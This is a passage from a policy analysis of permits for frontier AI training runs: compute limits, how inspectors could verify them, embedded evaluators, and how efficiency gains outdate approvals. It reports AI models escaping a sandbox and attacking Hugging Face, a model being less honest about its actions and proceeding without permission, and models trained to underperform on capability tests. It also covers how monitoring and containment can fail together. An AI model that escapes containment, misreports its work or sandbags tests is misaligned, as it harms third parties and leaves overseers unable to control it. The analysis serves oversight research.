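This weakens the argument from smaller runs because compute is only one of the things that can grow between runs. Here the important change was how long the model kept working. If the developer in the example tested its three smaller models on one-hour tasks and then trained the largest on week-long tasks, the table above would be falsely reassuring. The smaller runs need tasks at least as long as those in the run they are meant to justify. Even then, a smaller model may be unable to keep working for a week.

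Behaviour can also get worse from one version to the next. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September, did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and more likely to proceed without permission. OpenAI hopes to reuse the same base model for further RL, which suggests that it thinks the later training caused the problem. A safety case that relied on GPT-6 Astra's better scores would have been wrong, although OpenAI found the problem by testing the new model.

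A different assumption, that the sandbox would hold, failed in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert at the point about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

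The replay is encouraging but weak evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI's engineers already knew what had happened when they built the system. A better test came in September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration mistake. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI paused frontier training that month and restarted it on 1 October without internet access. When OpenAI used agents to attack the new arrangements, they still found ways to escape the isolated machines, and OpenAI reported and fixed the flaws.

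An approver should assume that containment will sometimes fail and ask how quickly the developer would notice. That depends on whether containment and monitoring tend to fail together. Suppose a model escapes in one run in ten and monitoring misses one escape in ten. If the two failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in 1% of runs, and the chance of at least one unnoticed escape in eight runs is about 8%. But a model skilled enough to escape may also be good at avoiding detection. If monitoring misses half of the escapes, that chance rises to about 34%. A safety case that multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards needs evidence that those safeguards fail independently.

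### A critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, argue that researchers who write safety cases for frontier AI use the term from older industries but leave out most of the method. In those industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. Work on frontier AI has concentrated on the decision to deploy. The developer tests the finished model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe enough. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, where safety comes from engineering decisions made throughout development and tests are only one step in the argument.

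They warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision the company has already made. They also object to a proposal for a separate pretraining safety case, because decisions at different stages affect one another. For example, a developer might remove dangerous biology from the pretraining data, but if it then wrote a separate case for RL, it could miss that the model was relearning the same material from some RL tasks.

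This criticism applies to envelopes, since the approver accepts an argument about training before anyone has written the argument about deployment. The best reply is that somebody has to decide whether to train before there is a finished model, and writing down the reasons then is better than leaving them unstated. A developer can also keep one safety case for the whole life of a model and have the approver review it at several stages. The developer then has to revisit what it wrote about the pretraining data if the RL tasks change. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this, noting that developers could adapt their framework for deciding whether to continue training.

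OpenAI's September guidelines also address some of the criticism. They cover decisions about training data and scoring, and the case is reopened when a new flaw is found. But they leave out pretraining and deployment, so they still separate stages that Feakins and colleagues would combine.

Engineers can often explain which part of an aircraft engine's design prevents a particular failure. AI developers can explain far less of a model's behaviour in this way, so they have to depend more on tests. An approver therefore has a reason to accept only small steps beyond what the developer has already tested.

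### An envelope that the evidence could support

For the example developer, a small step could mean a run that uses at most three times the compute of its largest tested run, with the same methods and tasks of similar length. The approver could at first approve only runs up to 10^25 FLOP, then approve the rest of the envelope once the three smaller models had met conditions set in advance. The factor of three has no special scientific basis, and a cautious approver might choose two. Either limit is easier to defend than letting a developer go straight from 10^24 to 3×10^25 FLOP.

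The first run at the full size would still have the weakest evidence behind it. An approver could review that run individually and give advance approval only to later runs of the same size. After the smaller runs and the first large one, the cluster would have time for six of these before the envelope expired, not counting time for tests. The developer could support them with evidence from a finished model that used the same amount of compute and similar training, which is much better evidence than a trend line. The developer would have to file more applications than under an envelope covering every run, but the approver would give advance approval only to the runs it understood best.

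The permit would have to include the safeguards, because the case for each run depends on them. The developer would have to observe the existing ban on live internet access, monitor all tool use, and maintain an automatic pause that works without human action.

None of this would establish the upper limit on the probability of catastrophe that Anthropic would ideally want. A developer would need about 3,000 comparable runs without a catastrophe to show from a safety record alone, at 95% confidence, that the risk was below one in a thousand per run. The evidence available today could support an envelope for repeated runs when a failure would be serious but recoverable. If the approver thought a single failure could be catastrophic, it would have no good basis for approving even repeated runs in advance.

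## How can an outsider check that training stayed inside the limits?

Nearly all the evidence about a training run is on the developer's own computers. An approver can ask for reports, but a developer that broke its permit terms could also falsify its reports, so the approver needs evidence that would be hard to fake. In the example envelope, an approver could feasibly get such evidence for total compute and the ban on internet access. The evidence is harder to get for training methods and weakest for dangerous skills.

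### Compute and the registered cluster

The envelope allows 3×10^25 FLOP per model on one registered cluster of 20,000 H100-class chips. The register lists each chip's serial number, owner and location, and an inspector can visit the site and compare a sample of chips with the list. Governments could also track new chips from the factory, because a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work with today's supply chain. Existing chips are harder to trace. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think about a million would remain unaccounted for even after more tracing.

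The register shows how much the cluster could compute, but not what the developer did with it. To find that out, the inspector can start with usage logs from the software that assigns work to the chips. These record when each job started and ended and how many chips it used, so the inspector can add up the jobs for one model and apply the hardware formula. But the developer runs that software and could edit the logs.

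Electricity use provides an independent check on the logs. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so the registered cluster would draw about 20. A full-size 43-day run would use roughly 21,000 megawatt-hours. If the logs showed an idle week while the power company's meter stayed at 20 megawatts, the inspector would know the logs were wrong.

However, the meter can't show which model the electricity was used for. Suppose the cluster runs at its normal speed for 87 days and performs 6×10^25 FLOP. The developer might have trained two models at the limit or one model at twice the limit, and the cluster would have used the same amount of electricity. The chips also use power when they run finished models for customers. Network measurements help distinguish this from pretraining, because thousands of chips constantly exchange updates during pretraining, whereas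 a finished model usually runs on much smaller groups of chips. RL is harder to recognise because the cluster spends much of its time generating attempts, which looks much like serving customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that chip monitoring begin by separating training from the use of existing models, and predicts that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

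Counters on the chips would be more precise than a power meter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses secure meters and monotonic counters, which can only go up. Today's chips have performance counters too, but the owner controls the software that reads them. Even a reliable counter gives only the chip's total for all models. An annual limit for the whole cluster would be much easier to verify than the example's per-model limit, because the inspector would not have to assign each operation to a model.

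All these checks depend on training taking place on the registered cluster. They are weaker if a developer spreads training over many sites or uses unregistered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think the hardest part of verification is finding undeclared chips.

### Methods, data and training records

An inspector can read the training code to check that it uses only methods on the permitted list. An expert could see which algorithm it uses, what tasks it sets and how it scores them. But the developer might show the inspector one program and run another, or leave some of the training data out of the files it hands over.

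A cryptographic commitment makes it difficult for a developer to change its records later without being detected. The developer runs each file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters called a fingerprint. Changing even one word of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its fingerprint. During the run, the developer sends the approver fingerprints of its code, its data and each checkpoint. An inspector can later request one of these files, recompute its fingerprint and check that the two match. A match proves that the file has not changed since the developer committed to it, but the file could have been false from the start.

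*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to test the record. Software on the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters for inspectors to retrieve. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show how that run produced the saved parameters. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

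The inspector then repeats parts of the training. For example, the inspector loads the checkpoint from noon, runs the recorded code on the recorded data for the next 15 minutes of training, and compares the result with the checkpoint from 12:15. If the developer used extra data or an unlisted method, the two checkpoints should differ. They will probably differ slightly even if the developer was honest, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The inspector has to allow for this, so a small breach could pass as rounding error. RL is harder to repeat because the record must also include the model's attempts and the responses of any programs it used.

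With a checkpoint every 15 minutes, a 43-day run produces about 4,100 records. Repeating them all would take as much compute as the original run, so the inspector checks a sample. Suppose 5% of the records are false. The probability that 60 randomly chosen records are all genuine is:

*0.95^60 ≈ 0.05*

The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The 60 checks take 15 hours on the full cluster, about 1.5% of the run's duration.

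This calculation requires every record to have the same chance of selection and each choice to be independent. The developer must commit to all the records before the inspector draws the sample, and must not be able to predict or influence the draw. If the inspector instead checked 60 consecutive records, and the false records also came from a single stretch of the run, the inspector would have only about a 6.5% chance of landing on any of them. The calculation also assumes that repeating a false record always exposes it. If repeating exposes a false record only half the time, the chance of finding one falls to 78%.

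Sampling is best at finding large violations. To train a model a third over the limit, the developer would have to hide 10^25 FLOP, about 4% of what the cluster can do in a year. If 4% of the year's records were false, 60 checks would have about a 91% chance of finding one. But an hour of fine-tuning on this cluster might be enough to teach a model a narrow skill. If the developer falsified only that hour in the 43-day run, 60 checks would have a 6% chance of finding it, and the inspector would need to repeat more than half the run to have a 95% chance.

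A sample includes only records that the developer handed over, so the inspector has to compare the total chip time in those records with the register and the electricity meter, and ask about any chip time the records don't explain.

### Processors that issue receipts

Hardware could take over much of this work. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a device called a flexHEG, based on an idea by the researcher davidad. It is a tamper-proof enclosure that contains an AI chip, the chip's memory and a second, "guarantee" processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. Under the example envelope, the system could work as follows:

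1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that its AI chip performs for a model.
2. It signs the count with a secret key stored inside the enclosure. Anyone can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without the key. The signed count serves as a receipt.
3. The guarantee processors send one another their receipts and add them up. In a full-size run, each of the 20,000 chips would contribute about 1.5×10^21 FLOP.
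4. They issue a signed statement that the model used less than 3×10^25 FLOP. The approver does not need to learn the exact total or anything about the model's design.
5. If the approver has made the limit a binding rule, the guarantee processors refuse further training once the total reaches it.
6. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the key, so the device can no longer sign anything. It could also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses.

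These receipts would solve the problem of assigning operations to a model, provided the system could detect when a new model was built from an old one's parameters. The same hardware could enforce the permit's expiry date. The approver would issue a digital licence that lasts 12 months, and the chips would not carry out large runs after it expired. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the chips could stop working unless their owner installed an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. This would let the approver change the rules without replacing the hardware.

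An approver could not rely on such a device today. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules. The nearest commercial technology is confidential computing, which encrypts data on the chip and can verify some facts about how the chip is running. In April 2025, they reported that it did not yet work for jobs spread over several AI chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. O'Gara and colleagues identify further problems, including building enclosures that can withstand attacks by governments, protecting the owner's private data, keeping costs down, and supporting the variety of chips and networks that developers use. Everyone who relied on the receipts would also have to trust the factories that made the enclosures. The H100s in the example have no such enclosures.

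### Coverage and readiness

The eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July 2026 include many of the same checks. The table shows how many proposals include each check. The last column gives a rough judgement of whether an approver could use the check now on a cluster whose owner cooperates.

| Check | Proposals (of 8) | What it can establish | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
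| On-site inspectors | 7 | Which chips are present and what code the developer shows | Yes |
| Register of chip locations | 7 | How much the cluster could compute | Yes |
| Reports of compute use | 5 | Compute per model, if the reports are honest | Yes |
| Power and network measurement | 4 | Total activity and, roughly, its type | Mostly |
| Verification on the chip | 4 | Compute per model | Not in tamper-proof form |
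| Cryptographic proof of training | 4 | That the training record is genuine | Needs more research |
| Re-running declared work | 3 | That code and data produced the checkpoint | Partly, since exact repetition is difficult |

The checks an approver could use today depend mainly on people and on the developer's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten think that permanent inspectors, cameras, measurements on and around the chips, and re-running would together be enough to control known chips, and that inspectors could cut the power if doubts remained. But they consider only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles.

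*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates the readiness of each as deployable now, two to three years away, five to ten years away, or speculative. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, uses the same scale for checks on models that are already in use. A high rating means that the underlying technology exists, not that the mechanism would defeat a cheat. Ansari found that 15 of the 20 checks on models in use rest on technology already in commercial operation, but none was adequate against a highly capable state operator. Usage logs have the same problem when they are used to check training, because they are available everywhere but prove little if the developer is dishonest.

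Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison covers checks for agreements that control hardware, so it understandably includes none that test what a model can do. An approver who adopted every check on the list would still have no way to enforce the example's capability terms.

### Capability limits and the internet ban

The log-perplexity floor of 0.85 is much easier to check than the other capability term. Scoring the 200-billion-parameter model on a held-out dataset of 10 million tokens takes about 4×10^18 FLOP, or half a second of the cluster's time. The approver should check the model's fingerprint first, so that the developer can't substitute a weaker model. The dataset also has to stay secret, or the developer could train on it. One solution is to run the test on a sealed computer from which neither side can copy the other's files.

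The ban on "High" cyber and biological capability is far harder to verify than a compute limit, because a capability test can only establish a minimum level of skill, while an inspector with enough access can establish an upper limit on the compute a model used. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says it is very difficult to learn much from such tests about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents.

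Better hardware wouldn't close this gap. A flexHEG could certify that a model scored below 30% on a hacking test, and could stop the run if the score went higher. But a developer might train the model to do badly on that test. Petrie and colleagues call robust testing a very difficult open problem, and expect that such training would also be very hard to detect without exposing the developer's private information.

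The internet ban is easier to verify because a cluster has a limited number of outside connections. An inspector could put a recording device on each one and look for traffic the permit does not allow. The inspector could also stage an escape without warning and measure how long the developer's monitoring takes to pause the run. That would test the safeguard more realistically than replaying an old incident.

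According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent tests of early model checkpoints since GPT-4, and outsiders assessed GPT-5 for hacking, deception and the ability to plan laboratory work, among other things. These tests informed decisions about deployment, but the example envelope requires a test about every four days during training, so the testers would have to be at the company for most of the run.

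### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two firms already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

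METR began work at Anthropic in October on stronger terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. But METR can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. The lack of access to the architecture would be a problem under the example envelope, because an inspector needs to know how many parameters a model uses per token to estimate its compute from its design.

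OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of the four assessors, and the assessors' announcements give some of the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
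| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest RL run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Depending on the task, the assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to staff. Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two seem to be allowed to interview employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive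 conversation with anyone OpenAI has not approved. As thezvi notes, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. He welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

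Even with full access, evaluators would not have time to read everything. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' work often left out key details or was wrong. In the worked example, RL alone could produce more than 100 million attempts, so evaluators could read only a tiny random sample and would depend on automatic monitoring to find rare failures.

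The published tasks for evaluators embedded at OpenAI concern alignment and safeguards. None includes adding up a model's training compute or comparing its training methods with an approved list. An approver who wanted embedded evaluators to enforce an envelope would have to give them both tasks and guarantee access to the records they need.

### Trade secrets

Developers have a commercial reason to refuse that access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company can't publish. An inspector would need the same information to check the first and third terms of the example envelope.

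Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes the negotiations that preceded the October agreement with METR. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and both feared evaluators might take secrets to a rival. One proposal would have had company employees watch the evaluators at work. Another would have stopped anyone from evaluating two companies at once. Anthropic disputed that this account described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for assessors.

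Technical methods could reduce how much inspectors need to see. A flexHEG's signed statement confirms that compute stayed below the limit without revealing the total. An inspector could re-run training records on a sealed computer at the developer's site that reports only whether the checkpoints match. Capability tests could work the same way, giving the approver the scores but not the model's parameters.

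The method list would be much harder to check this way. A computer can compare two numbers, but a person has to see a new training technique and judge whether it fits an approved entry such as "RL on ordinary programming tasks". The approver would therefore still need a few inspectors who could read the developer's code, bound by strict secrecy rules and temporarily banned from working for competitors afterwards. The public would have to take those inspectors' conclusions largely on trust.

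## How do changes to models, data and hardware outdate an approval?

Suppose the developer in the example trains one model in the first month of its permit and another in the twelfth. Both runs use 3×10^25 FLOP, the registered cluster and listed methods, and inspectors confirm this. But by the second run, the developer has had nearly a year to refine those methods, collect better data and replace failed chips with faster ones. The second model could be far more capable than the first, even though the two runs are the same size under the compute limit.

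### Better training methods

Researchers measure progress in training methods as an efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen. If a developer needed 6×10^25 FLOP to reach some level last year and needs 2×10^25 now, the gain is threefold. A run of 2×10^25 FLOP with the new methods then has an effective compute of 6×10^25 FLOP, measured against the old methods.

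Estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, largely because researchers measure different things. The lowest figures come from studies of prediction error. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, which is about 2.7-fold a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of ability by combining results from 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that:

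*ability = k × ln(training compute) + b*

Here k is how much ability increases with compute, and b is the quality of the training methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because the models in each generation share a training recipe but differ in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell each year by a factor of:

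*e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6*

The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. Using the Llama 2 models alone gives a 4x gain, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Allowing for statistical error, the gain ranges from 1x (no gain) to 50x.

Even so, the central estimate implies a large change over the life of a permit. At a fixed amount of compute, ability would rise by about 0.3 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Ho and colleagues also give a formula for converting a model's score into the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. By that formula, a rise of 0.3 triples the length.

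They get a higher figure, about ninefold a year, when they track the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models. Researchers at MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, have estimated catch-up progress, in which the compute a developer needs to match an ability that someone else's model already has falls 16- to 60-fold a year. These developers can copy published methods and train on the leading model's outputs. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the compute for the final training run doesn't include the compute that went into the teacher model.

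The table applies each estimate to the example envelope.

| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | What 3×10^25 FLOP is worth after a year | Limit that would keep effective compute constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | About 3-fold | 9×10^25 | 10^25 |
| Ability of the most capable models | About 6-fold | 1.8×10^26 | 5×10^24 |
| Ability of the models with the best methods | About 9-fold | 2.7×10^26 | 3.3×10^24 |
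| Catch-up progress | 16- to 60-fold | 4.8×10^26 to 1.8×10^27 | 1.9×10^24 to 5×10^23 |

The catch-up figures may be the most relevant to this permit. Its limit is close to the compute used for GPT-4, a 2023 model, so a developer that stays within it is mostly following others. To keep effective compute constant, an approver would have to lower the limit continually, halving it every seven to eight months for a threefold annual gain and every four to five months for a sixfold gain.

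A fixed schedule would still fit badly, because efficiency gains are uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to a single change, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, and transformers are the architecture behind most current language models. Most of the remaining gain came from a better balance between model size and training data. Efficiency gains may therefore weaken the link between compute and risk less gradually than Heim and Koessler suggested. A schedule based on the average would be too strict in most years and far too lenient in a year with a breakthrough.

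The gain from algorithmic improvements also depends on the size of the run. For tiny models trained with about 10^15 FLOP, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measures a gain of only 7.9-fold from all the improvements it tested. It estimates about 3,360-fold when it includes gains that grow with scale. A developer that tries a new architecture on small models could see little benefit and honestly report a minor change, then gain much more from it in the full-size run.

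Other developments could make a limit too strict. Heim and Koessler point out that regulators may learn that models of a certain size pose little risk, or that society may become better at withstanding attacks and failures. But attackers may become more numerous or more skilled. So both the level of ability that counts as dangerous and the ability that a given amount of compute produces can change during a permit.

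The example envelope's other terms would catch some of this drift. A new architecture would not be on the list of approved methods, and a much better pretraining method would lower the model's prediction error, eventually to the log-perplexity floor of 0.85. Neither term would catch improvements that make a model more capable without changing its prediction error much, and many of those come after pretraining.

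### Changes after pretraining

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training improves a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. If they are right, a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 1.5×10^26 to 6×10^26 FLOP. The estimates are from 2023, before the first reasoning models.

The scores from Ho and colleagues allow a rough comparison with a newer model. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scores 1.77. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released later that year, scores 2.28 at its high setting. Under their formula, the compute needed to close that gap without better methods would be larger by a factor of:

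*e^((2.28 − 1.77) ÷ 0.168) ≈ 21*

With the k values from individual Llama generations, the factor could be anywhere from about 13 to 70. OpenAI has not published details of how it trained either model, so part of the difference may have causes other than RL or longer reasoning.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that, on three of four measures, the best fit was a one-off jump in ability when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Within a few months, developers had increased their use of RL, trained models to write out their reasoning and given them more compute for each answer, so Epoch AI can't attribute the speed-up to any one change. An approver of the example envelope would not need to separate the effects of these changes, because its terms would allow all three.

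Ho and colleagues also found that the yearly rise in ability at the frontier increased from 0.35 to 0.69 in April 2024. An approver who granted a 12-month permit that month and extrapolated from the earlier trend would have expected only about half of the progress that followed.

In January 2025, Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most AI regulation relied on pretraining as the main source of new abilities, and warned that rules based on it could become ineffective just as developers turned to other methods. He also thought the gains from larger pretraining runs might be ending. That now looks too pessimistic, since OpenAI's pretraining results began to improve again with GPT-5.3. But an approver has to allow for progress from both pretraining and other methods, which strengthens his case against relying on pretraining compute.

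Some improvements can change what a model does without further training or any change to its parameters. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) lists the use of software tools, longer context (the amount of text a model can consider at once) and retrieval, which lets a model look up documents before answering.

A finished model can therefore become more dangerous after it has passed every test. Suppose testers find in month 2 that a model can't complete a cyberattack because it loses track of its earlier steps. In month 10, somebody releases software that keeps notes for the model and runs several copies together. The same model might now reach High capability in cybersecurity, but the developer stopped testing it when training ended. Falling computing costs have a similar effect. The testers gave the model as much reasoning time as a capable attacker could afford in month 2, but by month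 10 such an attacker could afford more.

### New data

The example envelope restricts the tasks used in RL but not the pretraining data, so the developer could replace all of that data between two runs and stay within the permit.

Better data makes models more capable without using more compute. Cohere, which develops language models, cites research in which removing duplicates and less useful text from the training data improved the models. It also notes that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The difference in size overstates the difference in compute, however, because a small model trained on more text can use much of the compute that a larger one would.

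The limited supply of text also gives developers a reason to change their data. Caputo cites an estimate that the world has around 300 trillion tokens of usable text. Leading models used about 15 trillion at the time, and he reports that companies already seemed to be running into difficulties. One response is to train on more synthetic data.

The invented wording for the compute limit counts the FLOP used to generate synthetic data, but the amount is small. If a model with 200 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens, it uses:

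*2 × (2×10^11) × 10^12 = 4×10^23 FLOP*

That is 1.3% of the limit. The count is the same whether the text comes from last year's model or a much better one of the same size, although the new model may learn far more from the better model's text.

The same problem affects distillation. The wording limits a teacher model to 3×10^25 FLOP, which would stop a developer from copying the abilities of a far larger model. With a sixfold efficiency gain, though, a teacher trained at that limit in month 12 has abilities that would have taken 1.8×10^26 FLOP when the approver set the limit. The models that learn from it become more capable too. A developer that uses another company's model as the teacher may not know how much compute went into it.

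Some distillation is unplanned. Public text now includes a great deal written by AI models, so a developer that downloads a newer copy of the web for each training run is likely to include outputs from stronger models each time.

Specialised data can raise one dangerous ability with very little effect on the permit's numbers. Suppose the developer replaces 1% of its 20 trillion pretraining tokens with technical material on pathogens. The total stays at 2.4×10^25 FLOP, and log-perplexity would hardly move unless the held-out dataset included similar material. The compute spent on that 1% would be:

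*6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^11) = 2.4×10^23 FLOP*

Cohere notes that the revoked US executive order set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that use biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The lower threshold was meant for specialised biological models and would not have covered this model. But it shows that the government thought much less training could matter when the data were biological.

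The developer would have to rely on capability tests to notice the change. The example envelope requires those tests every 3×10^24 FLOP. A developer that saved the material for the end of pretraining could train on all of it between two tests. The next test would reveal the new skill only if it included suitable biology tasks.

### New chips and safeguards

The unit in which an approver writes a limit determines whether faster chips weaken it. An approver might be tempted to use chip-hours, because the cluster's usage logs record them directly. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 1.44×10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the example limit would translate into:

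*(3×10^25) ÷ (1.44×10^18) ≈ 20.8 million chip-hours*

Now suppose the developer replaces the H100s with chips that are 2.5 times as fast. The new chips can perform 7.5×10^25 FLOP within the limit of 20.8 million chip-hours. If methods also improved sixfold that year, the run would be equivalent to 4.5×10^26 FLOP with the original methods, 15 times what the approver intended. Under a limit written in FLOP, the run would still have to stop at 3×10^25 FLOP, after 8.3 million chip-hours.

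Under the same FLOP limit, other conditions that the approver had assumed would change. A full-size run would take 17 days instead of 43, and the cluster could complete about 21 such runs a year instead of eight. The developer would reach a testing point about every 42 hours. If staff took 30 minutes to deal with an urgent alert, the model would receive 2.5 times as much training in that time as before.

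The example envelope refers to "20,000 H100-class chips", which does not make clear whether the faster chips are allowed. They could qualify if "class" means chips built for the same purpose. To avoid this, the approver could also limit the cluster's combined peak speed, to 2×10^19 FLOP/s in this case.

When a developer switches to lower-precision arithmetic, counting every 8-bit operation in full keeps the FLOP limit meaningful, but inspectors also need to recalibrate the electricity check. A full-size run on the original cluster uses about 21,000 megawatt-hours. If the chips perform twice as many operations for about the same power, that much electricity covers 6×10^25 FLOP instead of 3×10^25. An inspector who kept using the old ratio would miss half of the compute.

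Changes to security equipment can outdate an approval without affecting any number in it. If the developer replaces the device that blocks internet traffic, or updates the software that isolates the training machines, the earlier break-out tests apply to a setup it no longer uses. The replacement may be better, but nobody has shown that yet, and a single configuration mistake can be enough to defeat it, as OpenAI found in September 2026.

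Safeguards can also become outdated even when nobody changes them, as OpenAI found with a model it had trained to work unsupervised for very long periods. So the approver should treat the results of escape and monitoring tests as evidence about the specific combination of model and equipment tested.

### A faster pace of improvement

The estimates of efficiency gains cover past progress, and at least one leading developer has probably sped up since. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using internal data on training, compute and the results of unreleased models.

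thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings. As of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's own version of a combined benchmark index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. METR's overall judgement is less precise than the interval, and it would not be surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

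METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. This kind of acceleration weakens a permit that limits FLOP the most, because the developer can build more capable models without using more compute.

As a rough calculation, if training methods now improve at 1.9 times the old rate, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency becomes about 8-fold (3^1.9), and a sixfold gain becomes about 30-fold (6^1.9). After a year, a training run at the example limit of 3×10^25 FLOP would then match one that needed about 2.4×10^26 or 9×10^26 FLOP when the limit was set. The true figures could be higher, because if growth in compute has not sped up, methods and data must have sped up by more than overall progress has. They could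 also be lower, because METR measured test scores rather than efficiency.

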